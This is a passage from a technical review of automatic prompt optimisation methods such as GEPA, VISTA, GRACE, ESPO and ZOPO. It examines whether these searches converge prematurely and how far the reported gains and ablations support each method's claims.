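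Regularised evolution succeeds here partly because it keeps only offspring, each at least one token shorter than its parent, so the population has to keep changing. Under the simple algorithm, the population can stay the same for as long as the parents outscore their offspring. PromptQuine records every prompt it tests, so the best one can drop out of the population and still be selected at the end. But prompt length is a biased measure, because regularised evolution shortens prompts whether or not they improve. An optimiser model that can add, remove and rephrase text doesn't always shorten prompts, and discarding the parents might simply lose good prompts.

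The comparison also put fitness sharing at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues set the radius at two tokens, but three quarters of the offspring lose two or more, which puts them at or beyond the edge of their parent's radius. The parent therefore doesn't lower their scores. A larger radius might have worked better.

The final accuracies give mixed support to the case for exploration. On the Yelp task, GPT-2 scored 30.9 per cent with the original prompts, 39.9 per cent after the simple local search that deletes one token at a time, and 40.2 per cent after PromptQuine. Results varied by two or three points between starting prompts, so the 0.3-point difference between the two searches is not meaningful. Averaged over six classification tasks, however, GPT-2 scored 58.6 per cent after PromptQuine and 54.9 per cent after the local search.

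With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model from Meta, PromptQuine averaged 77.5 per cent and the local search 74.8. Most of that gap came from one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where PromptQuine scored 86.5 per cent and the local search 74.5. On the Yelp reviews the local search was slightly ahead, with 60.2 per cent against 59.7. PromptQuine's advantage doesn't come from wider exploration alone, because it also uses a finer score during the search, based on the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible labels, and re-ranks its best prompts at the end.

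A further experiment showed that variety without selection was not enough, because good prompts were too rare to find by generating candidates at random. Wang and colleagues used PromptQuine and a program that deleted tokens at random to generate 1,000 different prompts each. Random deletion found far fewer prompts that beat the local search, and its success rate relative to PromptQuine's fell towards zero as the starting prompts grew longer.

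### What an optimiser model tends to write

PromptQuine's changes are random deletions. When a language model writes the changes, it can narrow the search even before any selection takes place.

One reason is that a revised prompt tends to stay close to its parent. The optimiser model usually receives the full current prompt, and the easiest way to revise it is to keep most of the text. Often the instructions require this, as in APE's template for generating a variation with the same meaning. Keeping most of the text helps preserve whatever made the parent good, which a complete rewrite can lose, but it also carries forward phrases that nobody has tested separately.

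The other reason is that a language model tends to give similar answers to the same request. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) measured how similar a model's outputs were after successive stages of training. In one model, most of the similarity was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The average similarity at that stage was 0.79 out of a maximum of 1, and it rose to 0.82 after training on preferences between answers and to 0.83 after reinforcement learning. Across four models, the requests that drew the most similar answers after one stage were nearly the same ones after the next. The study did not ask models to improve prompts, so it is an inference that an optimiser model asked for ten rewrites will return ten similar ones.

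A more direct test concerns computer programs rather than prompts. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model alter a short program 300 times in a row. They accepted every valid change, so selection played no part. The programs, written in a small artificial language, steered an agent around a grid. To compare the programs' structures, they blanked out details such as "left" or "right" and kept only the arrangement of conditions, loops and sequences.

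Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 such chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps. A conventional operator that replaced random parts of the program produced about 143, so the programming language allowed many more skeletons than the model usually produced. Many chains ended in short cycles, in which the model changed one program into another and then back again. Gurkan and colleagues point to earlier work that found the same pattern in ordinary text, where repeated paraphrasing often ended with two versions alternating.

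The wording of the instruction greatly affected how many skeletons a chain contained. Chains averaged 1.7 skeletons when the instruction asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when it asked for "exploratory modifications", about as many as with random replacement. But wordings that looked alike sometimes led to very different results, so it was hard to predict which would work. The choice of model mattered too. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 had a single skeleton, and one from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning had 225, although Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and wording only once.

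If prompts behave like these programs, an instruction to make small, careful edits could keep a search in one place however many rounds it runs. Changing the instruction or the optimiser model might be enough to fix this. The experiment doesn't test the effect of selection, which could push the search out of its cycles or narrow it further.

### The defective seed

In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) report the most striking case of a prompt search missing a large improvement. They tested GEPA, in which an optimiser model uses failed answers to rewrite the prompt, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The target model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and the optimiser was the slightly larger Qwen3-8B.

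The seed was the official GEPA prompt for this task. It requires a step-by-step solution in JSON, a structured text format, with the field "final_answer" placed before "solution_pad", which holds the working. A language model writes from left to right, so the target model had to give its answer before doing any of the working. With this seed it solved 23.81 per cent of the test problems. When Liu and colleagues swapped the two fields and changed nothing else, it solved 85.59 per cent.

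GEPA never made the swap. After optimisation, accuracy on the test problems was 13.50 per cent, below the seed's. In the published trace of a run, the first revision that GEPA accepted kept the seed, including the order of the fields, and added five groups of guidelines. One guideline said that a "round trip" means doubling the one-way distance, and another gave the correct sum of 250, 375 and 320. The next accepted revision added advice on working out how late someone was for a bus. The target model's main problem was that it had to answer before calculating, and these additions, though plausible advice for a person who gets sums wrong, did not change that.

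The search failed even though no single family of prompts had taken over. Of the ten rewrites in the trace, seven started again from the seed, and GEPA had several accepted prompts to choose from. But every branch inherited the same field order. Liu and colleagues also classified the causes that the optimiser model gave for the failures, and field order was never among them, whether the optimiser model was Qwen3-8B or GPT-4o-mini.

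The search stalled because the optimiser model never proposed swapping the fields. It could have done so in any round, so the seed was not a local optimum either. Both optimiser models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might identify the problem.

Getting stuck doesn't by itself explain the fall in accuracy from 23.81 to 13.50 per cent, because a stuck search can return its seed prompt. In the published trace, GEPA's best prompt ranked above the seed on validation, solving 38 per cent of the 50 problems against the seed's 26 per cent. The gap between that 38 per cent and the 13.50 per cent on the test set is too wide to put down to chance in a 50-problem sample, and being stuck doesn't explain it either. With GPT-4o-mini as the optimiser model, the final accuracy was 23.43 per cent, almost the same as the seed's. The evidence that GEPA missed the defect is therefore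 stronger than the evidence that it made the prompt worse.

### Which part of VISTA made the repair

Liu and colleagues' own method, VISTA, reached 87.57 per cent from the same defective seed. It splits GEPA's single rewriting step in two. The optimiser model first proposes three possible causes of the failures, each with a label such as "reasoning strategy" or "edge case handling", and then writes one new prompt for each cause. The program tests the three prompts on eight examples and continues with the one that improves accuracy most, so it has a record of the fault each accepted change addressed.

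VISTA also explores in two ways. Each round has a 20 per cent chance of a random restart, in which the optimiser model ignores the current prompts and builds a new one from what the target model writes when given a blank prompt. Each proposed cause has a 10 per cent chance of being the optimiser model's own idea rather than coming from a list that Liu and colleagues wrote by hand.

They tested the parts by adding them to GEPA one at a time and by removing them from VISTA.

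| Version | Test accuracy from the defective seed (%) |
|---|---|
| GEPA | 13.50 |
| GEPA with random restarts | 15.69 |
| The same, with three rewrites tested in parallel | 20.17 |
| The same, with causes from the hand-written list | 79.98 |
| Full VISTA | 87.57 |
| VISTA without restarts | 86.81 |
| VISTA without restarts or the list | 22.97 |

Adding the list raised accuracy by about 60 points, and without it VISTA did no better than the unoptimised seed. The list's first entry describes the seed's exact defect, an output format that "requires the final answer before the reasoning steps". In VISTA's published trace, the optimiser model picked this entry in the first round, and accuracy on the validation problems rose from 30 to 78 per cent.

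Random restarts contributed little. They added about two points to GEPA and less than one to VISTA, and in one pair of settings that differed only in restarts, the setting without them scored more than five points higher. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences of this size may be chance. The experiment was also a weak test of restarts, because a 20 per cent chance of restarting in each of ten rounds gives only two restarts per run on average, and none in about one run in nine.

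The experiment shows that a search can miss a gain of more than 60 points because the optimiser model keeps proposing typical fixes without checking the seed prompt for faults. Restarts and extra candidates barely helped, so it doesn't show that general-purpose exploration would have found the gain. The improvement came from a person's knowledge of this particular fault. A list of common faults is still useful in practice, but it helps on a new task only if it includes that task's fault.

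Liu and colleagues argue that VISTA's advantage extends beyond this defect, because it also succeeded from a minimal seed that specified only a JSON object containing the answer. From that seed, GEPA raised accuracy from 20.67 to 21.68 per cent, and VISTA raised it to 85.67. But the minimal seed has much the same fault, because it leaves no room for any working. In the trace of VISTA's run, the change that raised accuracy by 50 points had the same field-order label.

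Both methods improved the repaired seed only slightly, from 85.59 per cent to 86.53 with GEPA and 87.34 with VISTA. The defect also mattered much less in a second test, on competition mathematics with GPT-4.1-mini as the target model, where the defective seed scored 38.67 per cent and the repaired one 40.00. Starting from the defective seed, VISTA reached 46.00 per cent and GEPA 44.00, a difference of three answers out of 150.

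Other bad seeds have proved easier to repair. *ESPO* (2026) started several optimisers from deliberately weak prompts, including one that told the target model to lean towards "negative" when judging the sentiment of tweets. That prompt scored 31.1 per cent. COPRO, which doesn't analyse failed answers, raised the score to 50.9 per cent, while GEPA reached 70.9 and the paper's own reflective method did slightly better. GEPA succeeded here but failed with the reversed fields, probably because a bias towards "negative" is easier to recognise from the errors it causes. Happy tweets are marked as unhappy, whereas reversed fields produce wrong sums that look like poor arithmetic.

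### Measured and asserted convergence

Papers on prompt optimisation often mention premature convergence without measuring it. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) compared several optimisers on TREC, a question-classification task, and attributed the early plateaus of existing methods to "premature convergence to local optima". It based this on a plot of the best test score against the number of prompts generated. The paper's own method, GRACE, scored higher on the same task, so the existing methods had plateaued below what was achievable. But the plot doesn't show whether their candidate prompts had become alike or whether noisy scores had hidden better ones.

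Even the two most direct studies measured less than they could have. Wang and colleagues describe a population of similar prompts but plot the best score and the shortest prompt rather than similarity. Liu and colleagues use a sketch of an imaginary landscape to illustrate how GEPA gets trapped. Their stronger evidence comes from reading the prompts, which showed the same defect round after round.

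Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, did measure narrowing. They used 15 language models as optimiser models on eight tasks. Two of the tasks were prompt optimisation, for summarising dialogues and for simplifying text, with GPT-4o-mini as the target model. The others included planning routes and packing bins. For each task, all the models began with the same population and the same selection rule, and each run had 30 generations of ten candidates. For the prompt tasks, Zhang and colleagues converted every candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that they could calculate distances between candidates. They defined the novelty of a candidate a as its distance D from the nearest earlier candidate b:

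novelty(a) = min over earlier b of D(a, b)

They also calculated how spread out the candidates in each generation were. A search's average novelty had no significant relation to its final score, although more novelty should have led to better scores if too little exploration were the main problem. The strongest optimiser models gradually concentrated their candidates in a small region, while weaker ones kept moving between distant regions and seldom improved on the candidates they had.

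The best predictor of success was how often a search beat its own previous best. It explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the model's ability to solve the task without any search. Larger steps from parent to offspring were associated with worse results, but this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for how often offspring beat their parents. Large changes seem to have hurt results because they were less likely to be improvements. Novelty raised the chance of a new best score within a generation, but only when the candidates were already close together.

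These findings give reason to doubt that a search is failing just because it narrows. Convergence is premature only if the search could have found a better prompt elsewhere with its remaining rollouts, and measuring similarity cannot show this. Liu and colleagues could show it for GEPA because they already knew of a better prompt.

However, Zhang and colleagues mostly compared different models, and a weak model may scatter its candidates because it is bad at improving them. Making a strong model explore more might have a different effect. In their one intervention, a model that was worse at refining candidates wrote part of each generation. Scores fell sharply in route planning and bin packing, but the effect was weaker and less consistent on the one prompt-optimisation task they tested. The two models may also have differed in other ways, so even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect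 of a wider search.

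## Methods that keep the search wide and what they gained

Zhang and colleagues mostly compared different optimiser models. A more direct test of premature convergence is to change a single method so that it keeps weaker but different prompts, then check whether the final prompt improves. VISTA's random restarts were a small test of this kind and barely helped. Four other methods go further. GEPA keeps prompts that do best on particular examples, MAP-Elites keeps prompts of different forms, GRACE compresses its prompt when progress stops, and ESPO rewrites the prompt in several ways at once.

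### How GEPA works

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) divides the available examples into a feedback set, which the optimiser model may read, and a validation set, used only for scoring. It starts with a pool containing only the seed prompt. Each round has five steps.

1. The program picks a parent prompt from the pool.
2. It runs the parent on three feedback examples. It records the target model's reasoning, the scores and any written comments from the scoring program, such as a list of documents that the system failed to find.
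3. The optimiser model reads the parent and these records and writes a new prompt. This step is called reflection. In a system with several prompts, the program takes them in turn and rewrites one per round.
4. The program runs the new prompt on the same three examples and discards it unless it scores higher than its parent. This check is the minibatch gate.
5. If the new prompt passes, the program runs it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

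When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

The resulting prompts are often long and specific. One seed prompt, for a system that searches Wikipedia twice before answering, only named the input and output fields. GEPA's version explained that the second search should look for documents the first had missed. It included an example in which the first summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, so the second search should be for the region.

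The gate saves rollouts, because rejecting a prompt takes six, while validating one on this task takes 300. But three examples give only a rough estimate of a prompt's quality. Suppose the parent answers 60 per cent of all examples correctly and answers are independent. A new prompt that answers 70 per cent correctly will pass the gate only 44 per cent of the time, one no better than its parent 34 per cent, and one ten points worse 25 per cent. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, examined 458 prompts that had passed the gate in GEPA and several variants of it. Only 233 of them beat their parents on the full validation set, and 171 did worse.

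Most of the selection therefore happens at full validation, which uses up the budget quickly. The run on the Wikipedia task had 6,871 rollouts, enough to validate at most 22 prompts, including the seed.

### Which prompts become parents

GEPA keeps the search wide mainly through how it chooses parent prompts. In this invented example, GEPA tests three prompts on four validation examples, and 1 marks a correct answer.

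| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The program first lists the prompts that reach the best score on each example: A and C on the first two, A on the third and B on the fourth. It then removes every dominated prompt. One prompt dominates another if it does at least as well on every example and better on at least one, so A dominates C. The remaining prompts, A and B, form the Pareto front. If f(p) is the number of examples on which prompt p has the best score, the program picks p as the parent with probability

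f(p) / Σ f(q), summed over all prompts q on the front

A leads on three examples and B on one, so A has a 75 per cent chance of being chosen for refinement and B a 25 per cent chance. A search that always refined the best prompt would use only A. A beam of two would keep A and C, although C solves nothing that A doesn't. GEPA keeps B despite its low average because B may contain an instruction that A lacks.

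*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a search on competition mathematics in which the gate rejected two proposals. A later prompt, which averaged 91.2 per cent on validation, stayed on the front because it did better on some problems than the prompt with the highest average.

The optimiser model rewrites one parent at a time, so keeping B doesn't combine its strengths with A's. B is useful only if one of its descendants also solves the examples that A solves. An optional step, Merge, can combine two lines of descent, but only in systems with several modules. It takes the prompt for one module from one line and the prompt for another module from the other.

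B could also be on the front by luck, because Agrawal and colleagues ran their target models with some randomness in the choice of words. If a model solves a hard example one time in ten regardless of the prompt, the chance that at least one of 20 prompts solves it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. A prompt that solves it by luck then counts as the best on that example, so some of the variety on the front is noise.

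### What GEPA gained

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks: answering questions from several documents, checking claims, following precise instructions, protecting private information, and two sets of mathematics problems. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target model, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 with the seed prompts to 65.2. MIPROv2 reached 58.7 with nearly the same number of rollouts. TextGrad, an earlier method that also rewrites prompts in response to written criticism, reached 59.1.

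With the smaller Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while MIPROv2 reached 47.8. Agrawal and colleagues also trained this model's weights with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO reached 48.9 using 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that GEPA beat GRPO by an average of six percentage points. GRPO still did better on one of the mathematics sets, scoring 38 per cent against GEPA's 32.

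These comparisons are between whole methods that differ in many ways. To isolate the effect of how parents are chosen, Agrawal and colleagues changed only GEPA's selection rule. One version always refined the prompt with the best average score, and another kept a beam of four prompts. The table gives the test scores with Qwen3-8B.

| Choice of parent | HotpotQA (questions) | IFBench (instructions) | HoVer (claims) | PUPA (privacy) | Average |
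|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt, no search | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Always the best average | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Beam of four | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| GEPA's Pareto front | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

Drawing parents from the Pareto front, rather than always refining the best prompt, roughly doubled the gain from 6.1 points to 12.4 and did best on all four tasks. In a published search tree, the version that always refined the best prompt found one improvement, then spent its remaining rollouts failing to improve it further. This comparison is the best evidence from GEPA that a narrow search wastes rollouts, because the optimiser model, the feedback and the number of rollouts all stayed the same.

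The size of the effect is less certain. Sampling error in the test examples adds an uncertainty of about two points to the four-task difference, and the variation between repeated searches is unknown because Agrawal and colleagues give only one score per task for each rule. On IFBench, the version that always refined the best prompt finished six points below the seed. Being stuck can't explain that drop, just as it can't explain GEPA's fall from the defective seed. The validation examples for IFBench came from a training collection, while the test used new kinds of instruction, so the search may have learned rules that didn't carry over. GEPA with Merge, which also draws its parents from the front, scored only 28.2 on the same task. Without IFBench, the lead over always refining the best prompt is still 5.8 points.

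*SEPO* (2026), a later method, supports the main finding. It keeps an archive of prompts and normally chooses parents by lexicase selection, which goes through the examples in random order and drops the prompts that do worse at each step. It averaged 61.1 per cent on five tasks, and 60.2 with GEPA's selection rule and the same budget. A version that didn't keep several lines of search averaged 56.4, so keeping several lines mattered more than the exact rule for choosing among prompts.

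### MAP-Elites and the shape of a prompt

GEPA defines variety by the examples that prompts solve. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm first developed for other fields, defines it by features the researcher chooses in advance. It divides the possible combinations of features into a grid of cells and keeps the best solution found in each. A new prompt competes only with the prompt already in its cell, so a strong prompt elsewhere can't displace it. In the toy example with steps and a fixed format, such a grid would have kept the 58-point prompt that asked only for steps, and adding the format would then have led to the 75-point prompt.

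In *Diverse Prompts*, Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025) applied this to prompts assembled from interchangeable parts: a request, an optional role for the model, some worked examples, and an optional instruction to think in a given number of steps. Their analysis used a grid with the number of examples on one axis and the number of reasoning steps on the other. Each run began with 50 random prompts and lasted ten generations. In each generation, the program tested 50 prompts on 50 questions each and randomly changed some of the prompts' parts. Santos and colleagues compared this search with random sampling on seven tasks and four open models of up to eight billion parameters.

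MAP-Elites filled more than 60 per cent of the grid with good prompts in 21 of the 28 combinations of task and model, compared with six for random sampling. The difference was statistically significant in seven combinations, all on two of the tasks.

The algorithm aims for greater coverage, which doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. Santos and colleagues compare how much of the grid the two methods filled, but not the accuracy of the best prompts each found. They also set a low threshold, counting a prompt as good if it scored above 55 per cent, although six of the seven tasks had only two possible answers. A model that guesses has about a 24 per cent chance of getting at least 28 of 50 such questions right, which is enough to pass. The coverage figures are consistent with a grid of 25 cells, so a run of 500 prompts would put an average of 20 in each. With that many prompts per cell, guessing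 alone could produce one counted as good in most cells.

The features correlated only weakly with accuracy, and the number of steps a prompt asked for had almost no correlation with it. That is to be expected, because Santos and colleagues limited every reply to three tokens to save time, so a model told to think in seven steps had no room to write them down. A grid built on such features will preserve prompts that look different but work about equally well.

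On the one task with three possible answers, a set of logic puzzles, MAP-Elites filled between 84 and 100 per cent of the grid, but only 20 per cent of the cells held a good prompt. Nearly all the good prompts contained no worked examples. Random sampling filled less of the grid but found just as many cells with good prompts, so the wider search was useful only for showing which kinds of prompt don't work.

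### GRACE: compress when progress stops

GRACE, the method in *No Loss, No Gain*, works on one prompt rather than a population, and keeps its search wide by occasionally making a large change to that prompt. At each step, the optimiser model reads three failed and three successful answers, then rewrites the prompt to fix the failures while keeping what works. GRACE accepts the new version only if it scores higher on the validation set. After five rejections in a row, the optimiser model shortens the current prompt by merging repeated instructions and replacing narrow rules with general ones. The search continues from the shortened prompt even if it scores worse.

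With DeepSeek-V3 as the target model, GRACE averaged 94.1 per cent on five difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 88.1 for ProTeGi and 89.4 for PromptAgent, which plans its edits with a tree search. All the methods used the same optimiser model, DeepSeek-R1, and the older ones could generate about 300 prompts each, while GRACE stopped at 80, so neither a stronger optimiser nor a larger prompt budget explains its lead.

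The paper tests the parts of GRACE separately on TREC, the question-classification task. With compression the score kept rising, whereas without it the score rose early and then fluctuated around one level. Without the rejection step, the search stalled repeatedly at lower scores even though compression was still active, so large changes were not enough without careful selection. The prompt improved quickly and then stalled when the feedback contained one success and five failures, and it improved slowly when that ratio was reversed.

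These curves show that compression helped on this task, but escaping a local optimum is only one possible reason. The paper reports that later edits tended to add rules for particular cases, which don't help on other examples. Removing such rules could improve a prompt by reducing overfitting, without moving the search to a new region. A useful control would replace the stalled prompt with a different one of the same length.

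A published trace from a task on whether one statement follows from another shows how small the gains can be. The score rose from 89.3 to 94.6 per cent in three steps and then stopped improving. It stayed at 94.6 after compression and reached 96.4 a few steps later. The scores move in units of 1.8 points, which corresponds to 56 examples, so the gain after compression was one more correct answer.

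### ESPO: diversify, then stabilise

*ESPO* attributes GEPA's shortcomings to too few errors per reflection, too little variety among rewrites, and unreliable selection, and it changes all three. The optimiser model first reads every training error and sorts them into three to seven patterns. It then rewrites the prompt using four strategies: correct the causes of the errors, merge redundant rules, soften rules that apply too often, or add facts about the task. Two further rounds combine and refine the best candidates, leaving up to ten.

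The last stage, bootstrap selection, is meant to avoid choosing a prompt that scored well by luck. The program draws 30 examples at random from the 30 in the validation set, with repeats allowed, and finds which prompt scores best on them. It does this 20 times and chooses the prompt with the most wins. But the resamples contain no new examples. With only two candidates, the prompt with the higher average on the validation set is also more likely to win each resample, so the procedure will usually choose the same prompt as a comparison of averages.

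ESPO averaged 74.7 per cent over seven tasks and GEPA 70.9 per cent, starting from the same deliberately weak seeds and using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both target and optimiser model. ESPO's prompts were about half as long as GEPA's, but length alone didn't explain the lead, because GEPA averaged 71.0 per cent when the researchers forced it to write shorter prompts. This weakens the idea that shortening helps by itself, although GRACE shortens prompts only after a stall, and its instructions to the optimiser model specify what kind of detail to remove.

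To separate the three changes, the researchers added them to GEPA in every combination on one task, judging the sentiment of tweets.

| Parts added to GEPA | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.6 |
| All errors diagnosed | 70.6 |
| Four rewriting strategies | 67.4 |
| Bootstrap selection | 72.2 |
| Diagnosis and strategies | 70.6 |
| Diagnosis and bootstrap | 70.8 |
| Strategies and bootstrap | 67.6 |
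| All three | 74.8 |

The four strategies are the part that widens the search. Adding them lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in plain GEPA and by 4.6 points in GEPA with bootstrap selection. The paper presents the first drop as proof that variety hurts without reliable selection, but the second drop was larger even though bootstrap selection was supposed to be reliable. The strategies helped only when diagnosis and bootstrap selection were both present, raising accuracy by 4.0 points. Averaged over the four possible comparisons, their effect was close to zero, while diagnosis added 2.8 points and bootstrap selection 2.1.

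Even these averages may reflect chance. With 500 test examples, each score has a margin of error of almost four points. The paper also reports a separate test of the full method without bootstrap selection, which should match the row for diagnosis and strategies, but the score is 73.8 per cent in the test and 70.6 in the table. That three-point gap is as large as most of the effects in the table. ESPO's ablation therefore gives no clear evidence that more varied rewriting helps or hurts.

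The strategies were also less varied than their names suggest, because one optimiser model wrote all the candidates. The candidates' scores on the same test examples had a correlation of 0.48, so different candidates often failed on the same examples.

### Whether a higher score means that the older method was stuck

Papers that introduce a more diverse method often conclude from its higher score that earlier methods were trapped. This follows only if variety caused the improvement, and new methods usually change other things too. For example, ESPO gives its optimiser model all the errors, whereas GEPA provides a few. GRACE adds successful answers to the feedback. GEPA gives its optimiser model written comments, while MIPROv2 searches a fixed set of instructions using scores alone.

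Any of these changes can shift results by several points. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a successor to GEPA with and without separate scores for each aspect of an answer. On a task of analysing support requests, the test score was 86.3 with the separate scores and 82.5 with only the total. They also found that a cheaper optimiser model consistently produced worse final results. Chen and colleagues made a smaller change to GEPA, replacing at most one of the three feedback examples in each round and keeping the budget and the choice of parents the same. Final validation scores rose by 0.7 to 3.0 points on six tasks, although two repeats on one of those tasks found no final gain.

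GEPA's selection experiment helps separate some of these effects. Across its four tasks with Qwen3-8B, MIPROv2 averaged 55.1, and the version of GEPA that always refined the best prompt averaged 54.9. With this model, reflection on errors gave no overall advantage over MIPROv2 until GEPA also chose prompts to refine from the Pareto front. Variety therefore seems to account for much of GEPA's lead. This doesn't show that MIPROv2 was stuck at a local optimum, because its fixed stock of instructions may have lacked the right one.

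Even when only the choice of parents changes, a higher score can have several explanations. The narrow search may have reached a prompt that the optimiser model could not improve, which is the local-optimum account. Or it may have picked a parent whose high validation score was partly luck, and spent its budget on a mediocre prompt. Drawing from several parents protects against both. The gain may also come from the minibatch gate. A new prompt passes the gate more easily when its parent is weak, so a search that often uses weaker parents may send more candidates to full validation. The best of a larger number will tend to score higher even if none of them comes from a new region.

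The ancestry of the winning prompt could help decide between these explanations. GEPA records the parent of every prompt in its pool, so researchers can check whether the winner descends from a prompt that did not have the best average score when GEPA chose it. If winners usually do, the wider search reached them by routes a greedy search would have ignored. If not, the benefit probably came from somewhere else. Researchers can't tell which is the case from the average scores in the selection experiment.

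## How smooth prompt space is and whether a nearby optimum is enough

GEPA's results suggest that a search does better when it develops several different prompts at once. According to the second position, good prompts are common, so a search with few rollouts should pick a promising region and improve on what it finds there. This works best in a smooth landscape, where similar prompts score alike and one improvement means others are likely nearby. In a rugged landscape, finding one improvement is little help in choosing what to try next.

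### ZOPO's case for searching locally

*Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to argue in full that a nearby optimum is enough. Hu and colleagues generated 300 random prompts for each of several tasks, measured their accuracy on validation examples, and plotted them on a map that placed similar prompts close together. Few prompts came close to 100 per cent accuracy, but many exceeded 50 per cent. They concluded that good local optima are plentiful and that searching for the global optimum wastes much of a small budget.

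The plots support a weaker conclusion, because Hu and colleagues counted prompts above 50 per cent as local optima without comparing them with their neighbours. They showed that fairly good prompts are common, but a search could still get stuck before reaching one. A score of 50 per cent is also poor on a task where other prompts reach 100.

Their method, ZOPO, estimates a gradient from scores alone, as follows.

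1. A language model writes a pool of several hundred prompts from examples of the task.
2. An embedding model converts each prompt into a vector z, so that similar prompts have similar vectors.
3. The program tests one prompt and fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the scores of the tested prompts near it. This model estimates μ(z), the direction in which the score rises fastest.
4. The program takes a step in that direction and moves to the nearest prompt in the pool.
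5. If the estimates remain uncertain for several steps, the program tests the current prompt's nearest neighbours before it moves on.

Step 4 follows the rule

zₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ + η μ(zₜ))

Here η sets the step length, and P maps the end of the step to the closest prompt in the pool. For example, if accuracy has been rising as prompts become more formal, ZOPO tries an even more formal prompt.

ZOPO depends on prompts with nearby embeddings having similar scores. Hu and colleagues tested this by replacing the embeddings with random ones, and ZOPO did clearly worse. Distance between embeddings therefore carries some information about accuracy, at least on these tasks.

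ZOPO was compared with other methods on 20 tasks, such as finding a synonym or sorting words, in which the optimiser has to infer the instruction from examples. ChatGPT was the target model, and each method could test 165 prompts. ZOPO had the highest score on 14 tasks, though on four of these it tied with another method at 100 per cent.

INSTINCT is the most useful comparison because it generates and embeds its prompts in the same way as ZOPO but searches the whole space for the global optimum. ZOPO scored higher on 12 of the 20 tasks, lower on four and the same on four, and averaged 62.6 per cent against INSTINCT's 59.1. Single tasks affected the averages a good deal, as ZOPO was 36 points ahead at telling causes from effects and 38 points behind at picking the odd word out. With three runs per task, the results give moderate support to local search under a tight budget.

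Hu and colleagues also report a task on which a nearby optimum was clearly not enough. When asked for the second letter of a word, the target model scored 25.7 per cent with ZOPO's prompts and 74.7 per cent with prompts from APE's simple sampling. They then gave ZOPO a pool written by ChatGPT instead of Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, and switched to another embedding. Accuracy on this task rose to 96.7 per cent, but accuracy on a rhyming task fell from 100 to 61 per cent. ZOPO writes no new prompts after the first step, so it can only find a good prompt if the pool already contains one. On such tasks, the contents of the pool probably mattered more than how ZOPO searched it.

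The evidence that many different prompts are adequate is stronger for school mathematics. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8 per cent. Three optimisation methods each found a different prompt that scored higher: ZOPO found "Let's find the solution by using the given information" (75.4), INSTINCT found "Let's think about it" (74.5), and a third method found "Let's use the prompt to solve the problem" (74.3). Each score has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so these three prompts worked about equally well. But all three are short, general encouragements to reason, and none supplies facts or rules that the target model might lack.

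### Editing a few words at a time

The later *Local Prompt Optimization* (Jain and Chowdhary, 2025) uses "local" differently, to mean part of the prompt's text. Before each rewrite, the optimiser model marks spans of at most five words as likely sources of the errors. It then changes only those spans.

Jain and Chowdhary added this step to iterative APE, ProTeGi and PE2, another method that learns from errors. GPT-4o was the optimiser model and GPT-3.5-turbo the target. On two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 1.5 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.3 to 3.0. On 27 varied reasoning tasks, the average gain was 2.3 points. The step also improved a company's 8,000-token prompt for choosing tools by six points. Restricting the edits in a prompt that long also helps by leaving the instructions for other tools unchanged.

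Jain and Chowdhary also report faster convergence, meaning that the best prompt appeared earlier in the search. On the mathematics problems, it appeared after two steps instead of four with ProTeGi, and after two instead of 2.5 with PE2. With APE it seems to have appeared later, after four steps instead of 2.5. The searches ran for only three steps, so a "4" apparently means that no new prompt beat the seed. An early best prompt can also mean that later steps brought no improvement, so the reported accuracies are better evidence for the method than the speed of convergence.

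Restricting where the optimiser model edits doesn't keep the new prompt close to the old one. In one example, the seed was "Let's think step by step", and the optimiser model marked "think" and most of "step by step" for editing. The final prompt is two sentences long. It keeps the instruction to think through each step, but adds instructions to read the problem carefully, understand it and verify every calculation. Jain and Chowdhary suggest that the method may work because it makes the optimiser model diagnose the fault before rewriting, so its gains don't show whether the landscape is smooth.

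Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 15 optimiser models is more directly relevant to local search in ZOPO's sense. The best optimisers concentrated on a small region of similar candidates. New best scores came mostly in the early generations, and they were less frequent when high-scoring candidates were spread over several distant regions. This fits the second position, but the analysis combined prompts with route planning, equations and bin packing, so it may not hold for prompts alone.

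### Two samples, two landscapes

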